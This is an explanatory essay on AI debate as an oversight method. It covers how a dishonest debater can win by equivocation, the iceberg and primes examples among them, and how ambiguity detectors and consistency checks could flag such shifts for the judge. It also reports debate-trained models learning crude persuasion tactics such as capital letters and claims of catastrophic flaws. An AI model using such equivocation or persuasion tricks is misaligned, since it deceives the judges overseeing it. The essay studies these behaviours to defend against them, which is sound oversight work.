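# Using language models to flag ambiguity and inconsistency for the judge of an AI debate

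## How a debater can win by shifting the meaning of a word

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two models argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them (a person or a weaker model) decides which made the more truthful and useful case. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Equivocation challenges that assumption. A debater equivocates by using a word in one sense at one step of an argument and in another sense at the next, so that each step looks right on its own but the conclusion is false. A language model reading the debate alongside the judge might catch such shifts and flag them.

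### Debate and argument graphs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original game, which is zero-sum. Both debaters state an answer and take turns making short statements, then the judge picks a winner. In the first example, about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line through a much larger tree of possible arguments, so Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers are never discussed. The same narrowing works for calculations. If Alice misstates how many primes there are in a huge range, she must also be wrong about one half of that range. Bob says which half, and they repeat the step until a single number remains for the judge to check.

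This narrowing is known as recursion, and later protocols make it an explicit rule. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people stood in for the models and debated tricky physics problems. Each debater made an argument of at most 250 characters, with two to four sub-claims supporting a claim, and raised objections to the other side's argument. When a debater contested an objection, the next round dealt with that objection alone. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The researchers wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

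Developers now use debate to train models, with another model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) reports on such training at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems. Adding an opponent recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The opponent also learned cruder methods of persuasion: bold type, capital letters and announcements of a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its critiques, accuracy collapsed. Debate also doesn't help every judge. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for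 statistical significance. A shift in a word's meaning is harder to notice than capital letters, and training that rewards whatever persuades the judge would reward it too.

An argument graph represents a debate as claims (nodes) joined by links of support or attack. An ordinary transcript leaves those links implicit, so readers have to reconstruct them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this. The study flattened argument graphs into numbered lists of statements, asked four models to rank the statements by strength, and compared the rankings with scores computed from the original graphs. With the best prompting method, the average rank correlation was 0.46 on short debates from the site Debatepedia and 0.35 on the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for the act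 with 11 arguments than for those with 33 and 39. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

The graph can help catch equivocation because it puts a claim next to the step that relies on it, even when several rounds of transcript separate the two. However, the links do not record which meaning a term has in each node. A link of support between two claims is useful only if the word they share has the same meaning in both.

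### One claim, two readings

A standard textbook example is the argument that the end of life is death, and happiness is also the end of life, so death must be happiness. "End" means ceasing in the first premise and purpose in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* explains that repeating the same words hides the change in meaning.

That example is unlikely to fool anyone, but the OpenAI researchers met a more effective version once they had introduced recursion. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y and argues in two steps, that X is true and that X implies Y. The claim X is ambiguous between X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks the first step, the debater says that X meant X1, which is easy to defend. If the opponent attacks the second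 step, the debater relies on X2, which does imply Y. The debater therefore never has to defend both steps on the same reading.

The worked example is a physics debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

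Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the trapped air has negligible weight. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres. Suppose 20 of those litres are trapped air and 70 are ice. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles until 90 litres of it are below the surface. The volume of submerged ice has risen by 20 litres, but the total displacement is still 90 litres, so the water level in the tub has not changed.

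| Reading of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would such an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone (X1) | Yes, from 70 to 90 litres | No, the ice only takes the place of the air |
| The ice and the trapped air (X2) | No, it stays at 90 litres | Yes, if the tub is full |

A sound argument needs a row with "yes" in both columns. When asked about the spill, the debater uses "the iceberg" to mean the whole object, including the air, but when asked about the displacement, the debater uses it to mean the ice that remains.

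Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the shift in meaning did not work reliably for the honest debater. The debater has to contrast what the opponent said in two different rounds, within a few hundred characters, for a judge who already finds the physics confusing. A rule that ambiguous arguments lose would not help either, because honest debaters cannot avoid ambiguity in so little space. For example, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has more readings than the two in the table. It can refer to the volume of ice under the waterline or to the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, and it can even include displaced air.

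If a word has only two possible readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. This is harder when defining a concept would take more text than the judge can read. The researchers illustrate this with a computation too long for anyone to check directly. The dishonest debater describes the machine's state at the beginning, middle and end of part of the computation. If the descriptions were exact, the honest debater could find the half that contains an error and challenge it. But when a state is too large to write out, any short description of it is ambiguous. An exponential number of readings of the middle state may then fit the beginning, and an exponential number may fit the end, even though no single reading fits both. The honest debater can't find out which half to attack with any feasible number of questions. The researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy,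 in which one debater questions an earlier copy of the other and quotes the answer to the judge.

Equivocation differs from the obfuscated arguments problem, another known weakness of recursive debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes that problem as one where a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument whose flaw the honest side could find only by solving an intractable problem. In the iceberg debate, the honest side knew where the flaw was but had trouble making the judge see it. A warning from a third party can help more in that situation.

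The 2018 experiments give a rough measure of how much a liar gains by not committing to an answer, although the debaters used no words. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels in total to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could leave it open and win if the judge settled on any wrong digit. With four pixels, the honest side's win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7%.

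### The single-reading test

The table of readings suggests a general test. An argument equivocates when no single reading makes both its premises and its inference acceptable, although each is acceptable on some reading. The test covers both because the shift in meaning can affect either, as an example from the OpenAI work shows. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are actually four. The debater argues that there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). If "between" includes both endpoints, the two premises are true, but adding them counts 5 twice. If the second range starts just above 5, the addition is legitimate, but the second premise is false.

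The second half of the test requires each part to be acceptable on some reading, which excludes arguments that merely contain a false premise. *On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003) illustrates this with two arguments. "Bats are mammals, bats have handles, so some mammals have handles" equivocates, because the first premise is true of the animal and the second is true of the sporting implement. "Bats are mammals, bats swim, so some mammals swim" also has no single reading on which both premises are true, supposing that bats do not swim. But it does not equivocate, because "bats swim" is then false on both readings, and the mistake does not depend on the ambiguity of "bats".

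It is harder to say what should count as "acceptable". Stoneham treats equivocation as a failure of evidence, not of logic: on every reading that makes the argument valid, the speaker lacks reasons for at least one premise. If the speaker never intended a single reading, Stoneham calls the argument invalid rather than equivocal. That distinction is of little use to a judge, who cannot see the speaker's intentions and faces an unsupported conclusion either way. His emphasis on reasons is more helpful, because it implies that applying the test requires some knowledge of the subject as well as the words, and the judge of an AI debate lacks that knowledge.

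Several other defects resemble ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates it from vagueness, where a term such as "bald", or "large" in "a large air bubble", has one meaning with borderline cases. A statement can also lack detail without being ambiguous. "I am going to visit my aunt" leaves out whether she is a mother's or a father's sister, but "aunt" has one meaning that covers both. Likewise, "the ice melted" leaves out how long the melting took. Words such as "I" refer to different things depending on who says them, but their meaning stays constant, and a tool that flagged every such word would overwhelm the judge with warnings.

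The line between ambiguous and unspecific words is not always clear. In the debate, "iceberg" had two distinct readings, one with trapped air and one without, and the outcome depended on which one the judge adopted. No dictionary lists these as separate senses, and a strict linguist might call the word unspecific rather than ambiguous. A check for equivocation therefore has to count a word as ambiguous whenever it has two or more distinct readings in context, even if dictionaries don't list them separately.

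### Why a single node hides the shift

A judge who sees only the node "the displacement of the iceberg increases", with a defence about the ice, correctly accepts it. A judge who sees only the step from increased displacement to spilled water, with a defence about the whole object, also correctly accepts it. Together, these correct verdicts support a false conclusion, even though neither node contains a mistake. Under the 2019 rules, the debate would descend into only one of these steps, and the researchers, to be cautious, let the malicious player choose which. Judges could consult earlier rounds for context, but they mainly judged the last one.

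Recursion hides ambiguity and also adds to it, because isolating a small piece of an argument removes the surrounding text that often made its meaning clear.

Irving and colleagues considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory, they noted, such a judge is enough, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that every move is legal and counting the final score. But a word in a debate, unlike a legal move in Go, can change its meaning partway through. They also worried about judges who must check inferences in unfamiliar vocabulary. In their example from category theory, forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, so a certain free functor is unique too. A judge who knows none of these terms can still check the pattern of the reasoning, but must assume that each term keeps the same meaning from line to line,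 and a debater who equivocates exploits that assumption.

Subtle cases show even more clearly why it is necessary to look beyond the wording. Stoneham discusses an argument that equality between people is impossible because individuals differ, that socialism presupposes equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" might mean uniform outcomes or equal treatment, and the wording does not settle whether the argument equivocates. One has to ask what reasons the speaker has for each premise and whether those reasons support both premises on the same reading of the word. In an argument graph, the reasons are in the nodes beneath each premise, on separate branches, so checking for equivocation requires comparing the branches.

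### Measuring a detector

Two terms describe relations between sentences that a detector could check.

- **Entailment:** one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "All the air escaped" entails "some of the air escaped", provided there was air to begin with.
- **Paraphrase:** a paraphrase says the same thing in other words. "The tub overflowed" and "water ran over the edge of the tub" are paraphrases.

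One way to tell readings of a sentence apart is to check what each entails. If "the iceberg" includes its air, "the iceberg's displacement increased" entails that the total volume of displaced water went up, but it doesn't if "the iceberg" means only the ice.

Three more terms describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a set of debates contains 1,000 pairs of nodes, 50 of which involve equivocation. A detector flags 100 pairs, 40 of them correctly.

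| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real cases that the detector flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are real cases | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that it flags | 60 of 950, or about 6% |

Most of the flags are wrong despite the seemingly low false-alarm rate, because harmless pairs greatly outnumber the others. In a real debate the imbalance could be worse. The largest graph that Sanayei and colleagues used has 39 arguments, which makes 741 possible pairs. If only one pair contained an equivocation, the detector in the example would raise about 47 false flags. Checking only directly linked pairs would cut that number sharply, but it would miss shifts in meaning between claims further apart in the graph.

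## The case for ambiguity detectors

One way to warn the judge is to run an ambiguity detector on every node in the argument graph before anyone builds on it. The detector would flag nodes with more than one reading, so that the judge knows where a debater could switch between meanings. The idea comes from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which deals with ordinary English and political claims rather than AI debate. The work was partly motivated by concern about deception, since a speaker can mislead people with an ambiguous sentence and later deny having meant it that way. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiEnt, short for "ambiguity in entailment", and tested the language models of the day on it. They then built a detector and ran it on politicians' statements.

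AmbiEnt covers sentences with several meanings, whereas *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) covers instructions that leave the model's intended task unclear.

### Ambiguity as a change in what follows

Linguists have several tests for ambiguity. One, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to affirm and deny the same word in a single sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, because "bank" has two meanings, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. Another test is to use a word once in two senses. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" would have to mean both "not dark" and "not heavy". These tests depend on a speaker's judgment of how a sentence sounds, which is unreliable in subtle cases.

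Listing every reading of a sentence is also impractical. Liu and colleagues cite a collection of sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses each, counting all the ways words such as "every" and "some" could interact.

AmbiEnt avoids both difficulties by using pairs of sentences. Labels show whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Most datasets of this kind give each pair one label, but AmbiEnt gives each pair every label that some reading supports. A pair with two or more labels counts as ambiguous, and each of its labels comes with a disambiguation, a rewrite that allows only the reading behind that label.

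| First sentence | Second sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are not a couple. | Both have spouses: neutral | They are married to each other: contradiction |
| Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle. | They solved it together. | They worked as a pair: entailment | Each solved it alone: contradiction |
| Then he sobered. | He was drunk. | He had been drinking: entailment | He became more sensible: neutral |
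| A study found that nearly half of Americans favour gun control. | The study found that half of Americans favour it. | "Half" means about half: entailment | "Half" means exactly half: contradiction |

Of the 1,645 pairs, 35.2% are ambiguous. The others have a single label, so a model that sees ambiguity everywhere will also do badly.

This definition suits arguments because the judge of an argument needs to know what follows from what. A second reading is harmless if it leaves every inference unchanged. "She walked to the bank" is ambiguous, but on either reading it follows that she walked somewhere. But on some readings and not others, the iceberg sentence from the physics debate entails that the water in the tub rises, so that pair of sentences would get two labels.

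The definition also covers readings that no dictionary lists. When the researchers sorted 100 of the ambiguous pairs by type, only 20% were ambiguous because a word had several senses. The largest group, about 45%, involved a gap between what a sentence literally means and what people would normally take it to convey. In other pairs, the ambiguity came from grammar, from what a pronoun refers to, or from how much of the sentence a word such as "not" applies to.

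The researchers left out pairs that were merely vague, such as "He is six feet tall" and "He is tall".

The researchers wrote or selected 142 of the pairs themselves, some from linguistics textbooks. To get the rest, they took pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, added similar pairs, and prompted InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write more of the same kind. This produced 104,071 pairs, which automatic filters cut to 16,826. Linguistics students then annotated 2,616 of these, with two students per pair, and the researchers merged the annotations and discarded poor examples, leaving 1,503.

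One of the filters used to build the generated part of AmbiEnt kept a pair only if an existing entailment model gave at least a 5% probability to more than one label. That part therefore contains no ambiguity that the model missed completely, so the benchmark may overstate how well detectors of the same type work.

### Whether people see the readings

A flag helps only if the judge can recognise the ambiguity behind it. To find out whether ordinary readers can, Liu and colleagues showed each ambiguous pair to nine crowdworkers. The workers first chose a single label for the pair. They then saw the ambiguous sentence alone, followed by three candidate interpretations, and marked the ones they thought possible. Usually two of the candidates were the dataset's disambiguations, and the third was a distractor made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, the workers labelled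 the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

Fleiss's kappa measures how much several people agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The workers' kappa was 0.12 on the original pairs, hardly better than chance, and 0.67 on the disambiguated pairs, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

The John and Anna example illustrates the change. Given the original sentence, five workers chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". When the sentence specified that the two were married to each other, all nine chose "contradiction". When it specified only that both were married, seven chose "neutral". Most of the disagreement had come from workers reading the sentence in different ways. A later study of entailment, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), provides similar evidence, since its annotators remained confident even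 when they disagreed.

The workers accepted 96.7% of the true disambiguations as possible interpretations, and 46.7% of the distractors. They accepted so many distractors because translation often left the meaning intact. One distractor, "It is March, and they are to be married in December", was close enough to the original that eight of nine workers accepted it. In 89.7% of cases, the majority recognised every reading and confirmed the dataset's labels. Liu and colleagues used this figure as the human standard for their tests of models.

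These workers had all passed a qualifying test, and someone else had already written out the readings for them. The experiment therefore did not show that people find the readings unaided, and the low agreement on the original pairs gives some reason to doubt that they do. That doubt supports the case for a detector, because if readers settle on different readings of a sentence but can see the alternatives once someone writes them down, a tool that writes them down would show the judge readings they had not noticed.

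### What the models of 2023 could do

A language model is the obvious candidate for that job, and Liu and colleagues tested six, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In the hardest test, they told each model that an ambiguity made a claim impossible to settle, showed it four solved examples, and asked for the interpretations that would make the claim true, false or inconclusive. Crowdworkers checked the answers for 50 pairs and judged 32% of GPT-4's answers correct, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and none for FLAN-T5, a Google model. With only 50 pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 32% and 90% is too wide to be sampling error.

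Even some of the correct answers were less helpful than they looked. For example, "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that he ignores her advice in order to follow his dreams, or that following his dreams is what she advises. ChatGPT repeated the sentence twice, adding "and therefore does follow his dreams" the first time and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" the second. The workers could accept these answers because each addition forces one reading, but a judge who received such a flag would still have to find the words that cause the ambiguity.

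Another test asked only for true or false. Each question combined an ambiguous sentence with one of its disambiguations, in four forms.

| Statement about the sentence | Right answer | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| It may mean this | True | 91.6% |
| It does not necessarily mean this | True | 68.8% |
| It cannot mean this | False | 81.8% |
| It can only mean this | False | 9.9% |

GPT-4 averaged 63.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It got all four forms right for 2.5% of disambiguations, fewer than the 6.25% expected from guessing. The last row accounts for much of the failure. GPT-4 usually answered that a suggested reading was possible, and then nearly always answered that no other reading was. For 76% of pairs of readings of the same sentence, it answered that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

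A model that behaved like GPT-4 would have a serious fault as an assistant to a debate judge. If a debater shifted between two readings of a claim, the model would endorse each reading, when asked about it, as the only possible one.

A further test required no answers from the models and gave a more hopeful result. For a disambiguation *d* of an ambiguous sentence *a*, the researchers had a model write 100 continuations, each a sentence *c* that might come next. They then averaged this quantity over the continuations:

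log P(*c* | *d*) − log P(*c* | *a*)

P(*c* | *d*) is the probability the model gives the continuation after the disambiguation, and P(*c* | *a*) is its probability after the ambiguous sentence. The average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small value means that, judging by the model's predictions, the ambiguous sentence leaves that reading open. For comparison, the researchers made a distractor by replacing a noun in the ambiguous sentence with another of the same category, such as "school" with "library". A model passed if every true disambiguation had a smaller divergence than the distractor.

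FLAN-T5 passed for 81.0% of sentences, compared with 32.8% expected by chance, even though it had failed completely at writing disambiguations. Its predictions seem to have reflected readings it could not write out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too easy, because a swapped noun often changes the topic altogether. They could not run the test on GPT-4 because its interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

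All of these models are now obsolete, but in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still tended to assume one interpretation and answer immediately when the prompt did not mention ambiguity.

### Letting an entailment model give two labels

A detector can be useful just by reporting that a pair of sentences deserves more than one label, without writing out the readings. A multilabel entailment model can do this because it can output any combination of the three labels, while an ordinary entailment model has to choose one.

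AmbiEnt was too small to train on, so Liu and colleagues trained such models on older datasets in which annotators had disagreed, then used 100 AmbiEnt pairs to adjust the models. All of them started from RoBERTa-large, a small language model even for 2023. Some estimated the probability that the second sentence was true, and others estimated how annotators would divide between the labels. The most accurate model chose directly among the seven possible combinations of labels. It predicted the exact set of labels for 43.6% of pairs, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, and for 37.8% of pairs it was also right about every disambiguation.

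For the political claims, the researchers used a different model, trained on WANLI, a dataset with two annotations for each pair. It scored the three labels separately and output every label whose score passed a threshold. It found the exact set of labels less often, 35.1% of the time, but had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaging 72.5% across the labels. A detector that only has to distinguish one label from several can tolerate some errors about which labels they are.

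### The detector for political claims

The claims came from a dataset that Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) built for *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*. They drew on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates statements from "true" to "pants on fire", and left out claims with three or fewer verbs because many of these depended on a single statistic. The remaining claims average about 34 words and punctuation marks, not much shorter than the 250-character arguments in the OpenAI debates. Each comes with a paragraph giving the fact-checkers' main reasons for their rating.

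Liu and colleagues read the fact-checks of 200 of these claims. They marked a claim as ambiguous if its fact-check described an ambiguity, whether or not they saw one themselves. The detector then handled each claim in three steps.

1. InstructGPT wrote five paraphrases of the claim.
2. The multilabel entailment model compared the claim with each paraphrase. The claim was the first sentence of the pair and the paraphrase was the second.
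3. If any of the five pairs received two or more labels, the detector flagged the claim.

The method works because a paraphrase of an ambiguous claim must either keep the ambiguity or settle on one reading. If it settles on one reading, it follows from the claim on that reading but may not follow on the other, in which case a good entailment model should give two labels. If it keeps the ambiguity, the model may not detect the ambiguity, so the detector uses five paraphrases to have five chances of finding it. The tendency of paraphrases to settle on one reading is a problem for any check that relies on them keeping the original meaning.

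One claim in the set was that the market crashed when Barack Obama was elected president. A paraphrase said that the stock market reacted immediately to his election, and the model labelled the pair both "entailment" and "neutral". The paraphrase follows if the claim means that the election caused the crash, but not if it is only about timing. PolitiFact had noticed this ambiguity and rated the claim "barely true". The dataset's annotators, who wrote out the questions that each fact-check answered, had noticed it too and asked, "Did Obama cause the stock market crash when he was elected?"

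This example shows two advantages for a judge. First, the paraphrase that triggers a flag also points to the source of the ambiguity, so the judge can compare two short sentences instead of searching the claim for a problem. This helps because AmbiEnt's labels do not mark which words cause the ambiguity, a limit that *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) also notes. Second, the entailment model had to judge only what would follow from the claim, so it did not need to know what the market had done in 2008. Such judgments are often possible without knowing whether the claim is true.

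The method also takes little compute. In a graph of 39 arguments, checking each one against five paraphrases takes 195 comparisons, about a quarter of the number needed to compare every pair of arguments.

### Eight flags for each confirmed case

The detector had a recall of 88.8%, the share of claims it caught among those whose ambiguity the fact-checkers had described. Its precision was 12.4%, so the fact-checkers' comments confirmed about one in eight of its flags.

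These percentages also show roughly how often the detector flagged a claim. With 200 claims, only two sets of counts come close to matching both percentages. Either the detector flagged 129 claims and caught 16 of the 18 ambiguous ones, or it flagged 193 or 194 and caught 24 of 27. Flagging all 200 claims would have given 9% precision in the first case and 13.5% in the second. Judged against the fact-checks alone, this detector was at best slightly more selective than one that flagged everything, so its high recall is much less impressive than it first appears.

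Liu and colleagues reply that the fact-checks are an incomplete standard. Among the unconfirmed flags, they found many real ambiguities that the fact-checkers had not mentioned. One flagged claim was that Donald Trump had said on his very first day in office he would require schools to let people carry guns into classrooms. "On his very first day" could describe when he said it, as in one paraphrase, or when he would impose the requirement. PolitiFact had rated the claim "true" without mentioning the ambiguity.

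This reply is worth taking seriously. Fact-checkers explain what decided their rating and have no reason to list every other way of reading a sentence. They can also struggle with ambiguity themselves. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) cites research in which even expert fact-checkers often disagreed, mainly over claims that were ambiguous or partly true.

But Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the unconfirmed flags were real ambiguities, and one of their own examples is doubtful. The claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before they can apply for parole. InstructGPT's paraphrase placed Rhode Island among the states with the longest waits, and the entailment model gave the pair all three labels. The researchers argue that "dead last" could mean the shortest or the longest, depending on the speaker's stance. A simpler explanation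 is that InstructGPT misread the claim, since last place in length of time would normally mean the shortest time. Bad paraphrases can trigger flags too, and so can an entailment model that is merely unsure. Liu and colleagues have published their annotations and the detector's results, so someone could relabel the flags and count how many were genuine.

If most of them were, the detector would be more accurate than its precision suggests, but many of its flags might point the judge to real ambiguities that no one was exploiting. In a debate with 39 arguments, the judge would receive about 25 flags even at the lower of the two rates, 129 in 200. The flags would be more selective if the detector compared each node with the claim it supports, as well as with paraphrases of the node. Two labels would then mean that the support depends on the reading, as it does in the iceberg debate.

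This kind of detector can also miss an equivocation when each sentence is clear by itself, as in the argument about death and happiness.

Even so, a missed equivocation is worse than an unnecessary flag, because it can decide the debate, while the flag only takes the judge the time to read two sentences. That favours high recall, up to the point where the judge stops reading the flags. There is also plenty of room to improve the components, since InstructGPT and RoBERTa are both far weaker than current models.

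One improvement would be to use a claim's context to work out the reading that its defender needs. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos did something similar for fact-checking, training models to rewrite a claim so that a given passage of evidence clearly supports it. One claim was "The king of Cambodia does have power", and the evidence was that the constitution gives the king no political power, although King Norodom Sihanouk's word often carried influence. The rewritten claim was that the king has no political power but has had influence. Human evaluators judged the best model successful 72% of the time. This task was easier than GPT-4's on AmbiEnt, because the model had evidence to work from and needed to produce only one reading. In an argument graph, the nodes beneath a claim could serve as the evidence.

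## The case for consistency checks where no one knows the right answer

In a consistency check, someone asks a debater several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be true, whereas an ambiguity detector examines the debater's sentences. The person asking doesn't need to know which answers are right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to find mistakes in models that outperform the people evaluating them. They tested chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments rather than debaters, but the judge of an AI debate has the same problem of evaluating more capable models.

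### A rule that true answers must obey

One of their examples is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model answers 40%, we can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

In general, let *f* be the model and x₁, x₂, … its inputs. P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

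P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(*f*(x₁), *f*(x₂), …)

In the example, P is the fact that the event in one question cannot happen without the event in the other, and Q is the requirement that the former's probability be no higher than the latter's. A person can check both P and Q without knowing the true answer to either question.

One violation proves that the model is wrong somewhere, though it doesn't show where. Passing the checks proves much less, because the model may break a rule on inputs nobody tried or be wrong in a way that breaks no rule. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call it metamorphic testing.

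A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real mistake, and complete if it finds every mistake. In a flagging tool, these would mean high precision and high recall. Fluri and colleagues favoured soundness, mostly using rules that hold without exception and accepting that they would miss some mistakes. The ambiguity detector for political claims had the opposite trade-off, catching most of the known cases but also raising many unconfirmed flags.

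### Rare but large errors in chess

Chess engines are already far better than any human player. People can see that an engine wins, but they cannot tell whether it has judged a particular position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules that any amateur can understand.

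| What should leave the evaluation unchanged | Positions tested | Off by more than 0.05 | Off by more than 0.25 | Off by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

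Large violations were rare, occurring on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%), but some of the errors were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering made violations of the recommended-move rule only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the violation.

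Deliberately searching for violations worked better than sampling boards at random. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards that had produced the largest disagreements. It found disagreements above 0.75 on 0.09% of boards, nine times the rate of random sampling. It found fewer small disagreements, but a judge would care mostly about the large ones. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to search for contradictions, since exposing a blatant one is a good way to win.

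Engines of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish, another engine, until each was about as strong as Leela. The version that evaluates positions with a neural network broke the recommended-move rule by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions, compared with 1.6% for the version that uses hand-written criteria. The second version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength, and with equal search it was no more consistent than the first.

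### Forecasts and legal judgments

No one can yet check the answers to forecasting questions. Fluri and colleagues put 380 of them, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
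| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as how many people will have climbed Everest by 2028, 2032 or 2036, where the answer for a later year cannot be lower than the answer for an earlier one. Asking exactly the same question four times showed that randomness in the models' output accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

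Telling the models to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut GPT-4's strong negation violations to 2.9%, but did not improve its consistency on rewording or conditional probabilities. A model can learn to satisfy one rule without becoming consistent in general.

One of the two legal tests used a small model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether a country had violated someone's rights. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases, checking by hand that the meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases that had been close to begin with. When they picked the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. Picking that fact required access to the model's internals, which a debate judge may not have.

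In the other part, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Even lawyers who disagree about who deserves bail would agree that an extra crime should not improve a suspect's chances.

### Turning violations into money

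The scales in the 2023 tests differed from rule to rule, so a violation of one rule was hard to compare with a violation of another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and gave them a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, the score is

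−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The score is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but they score nearly 0.06, because an error of that size matters more when the model is almost certain. By this standard, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets. It failed 27% of the checks on whether an event is no more likely than something it implies.

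The researchers then tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions made from news |
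|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
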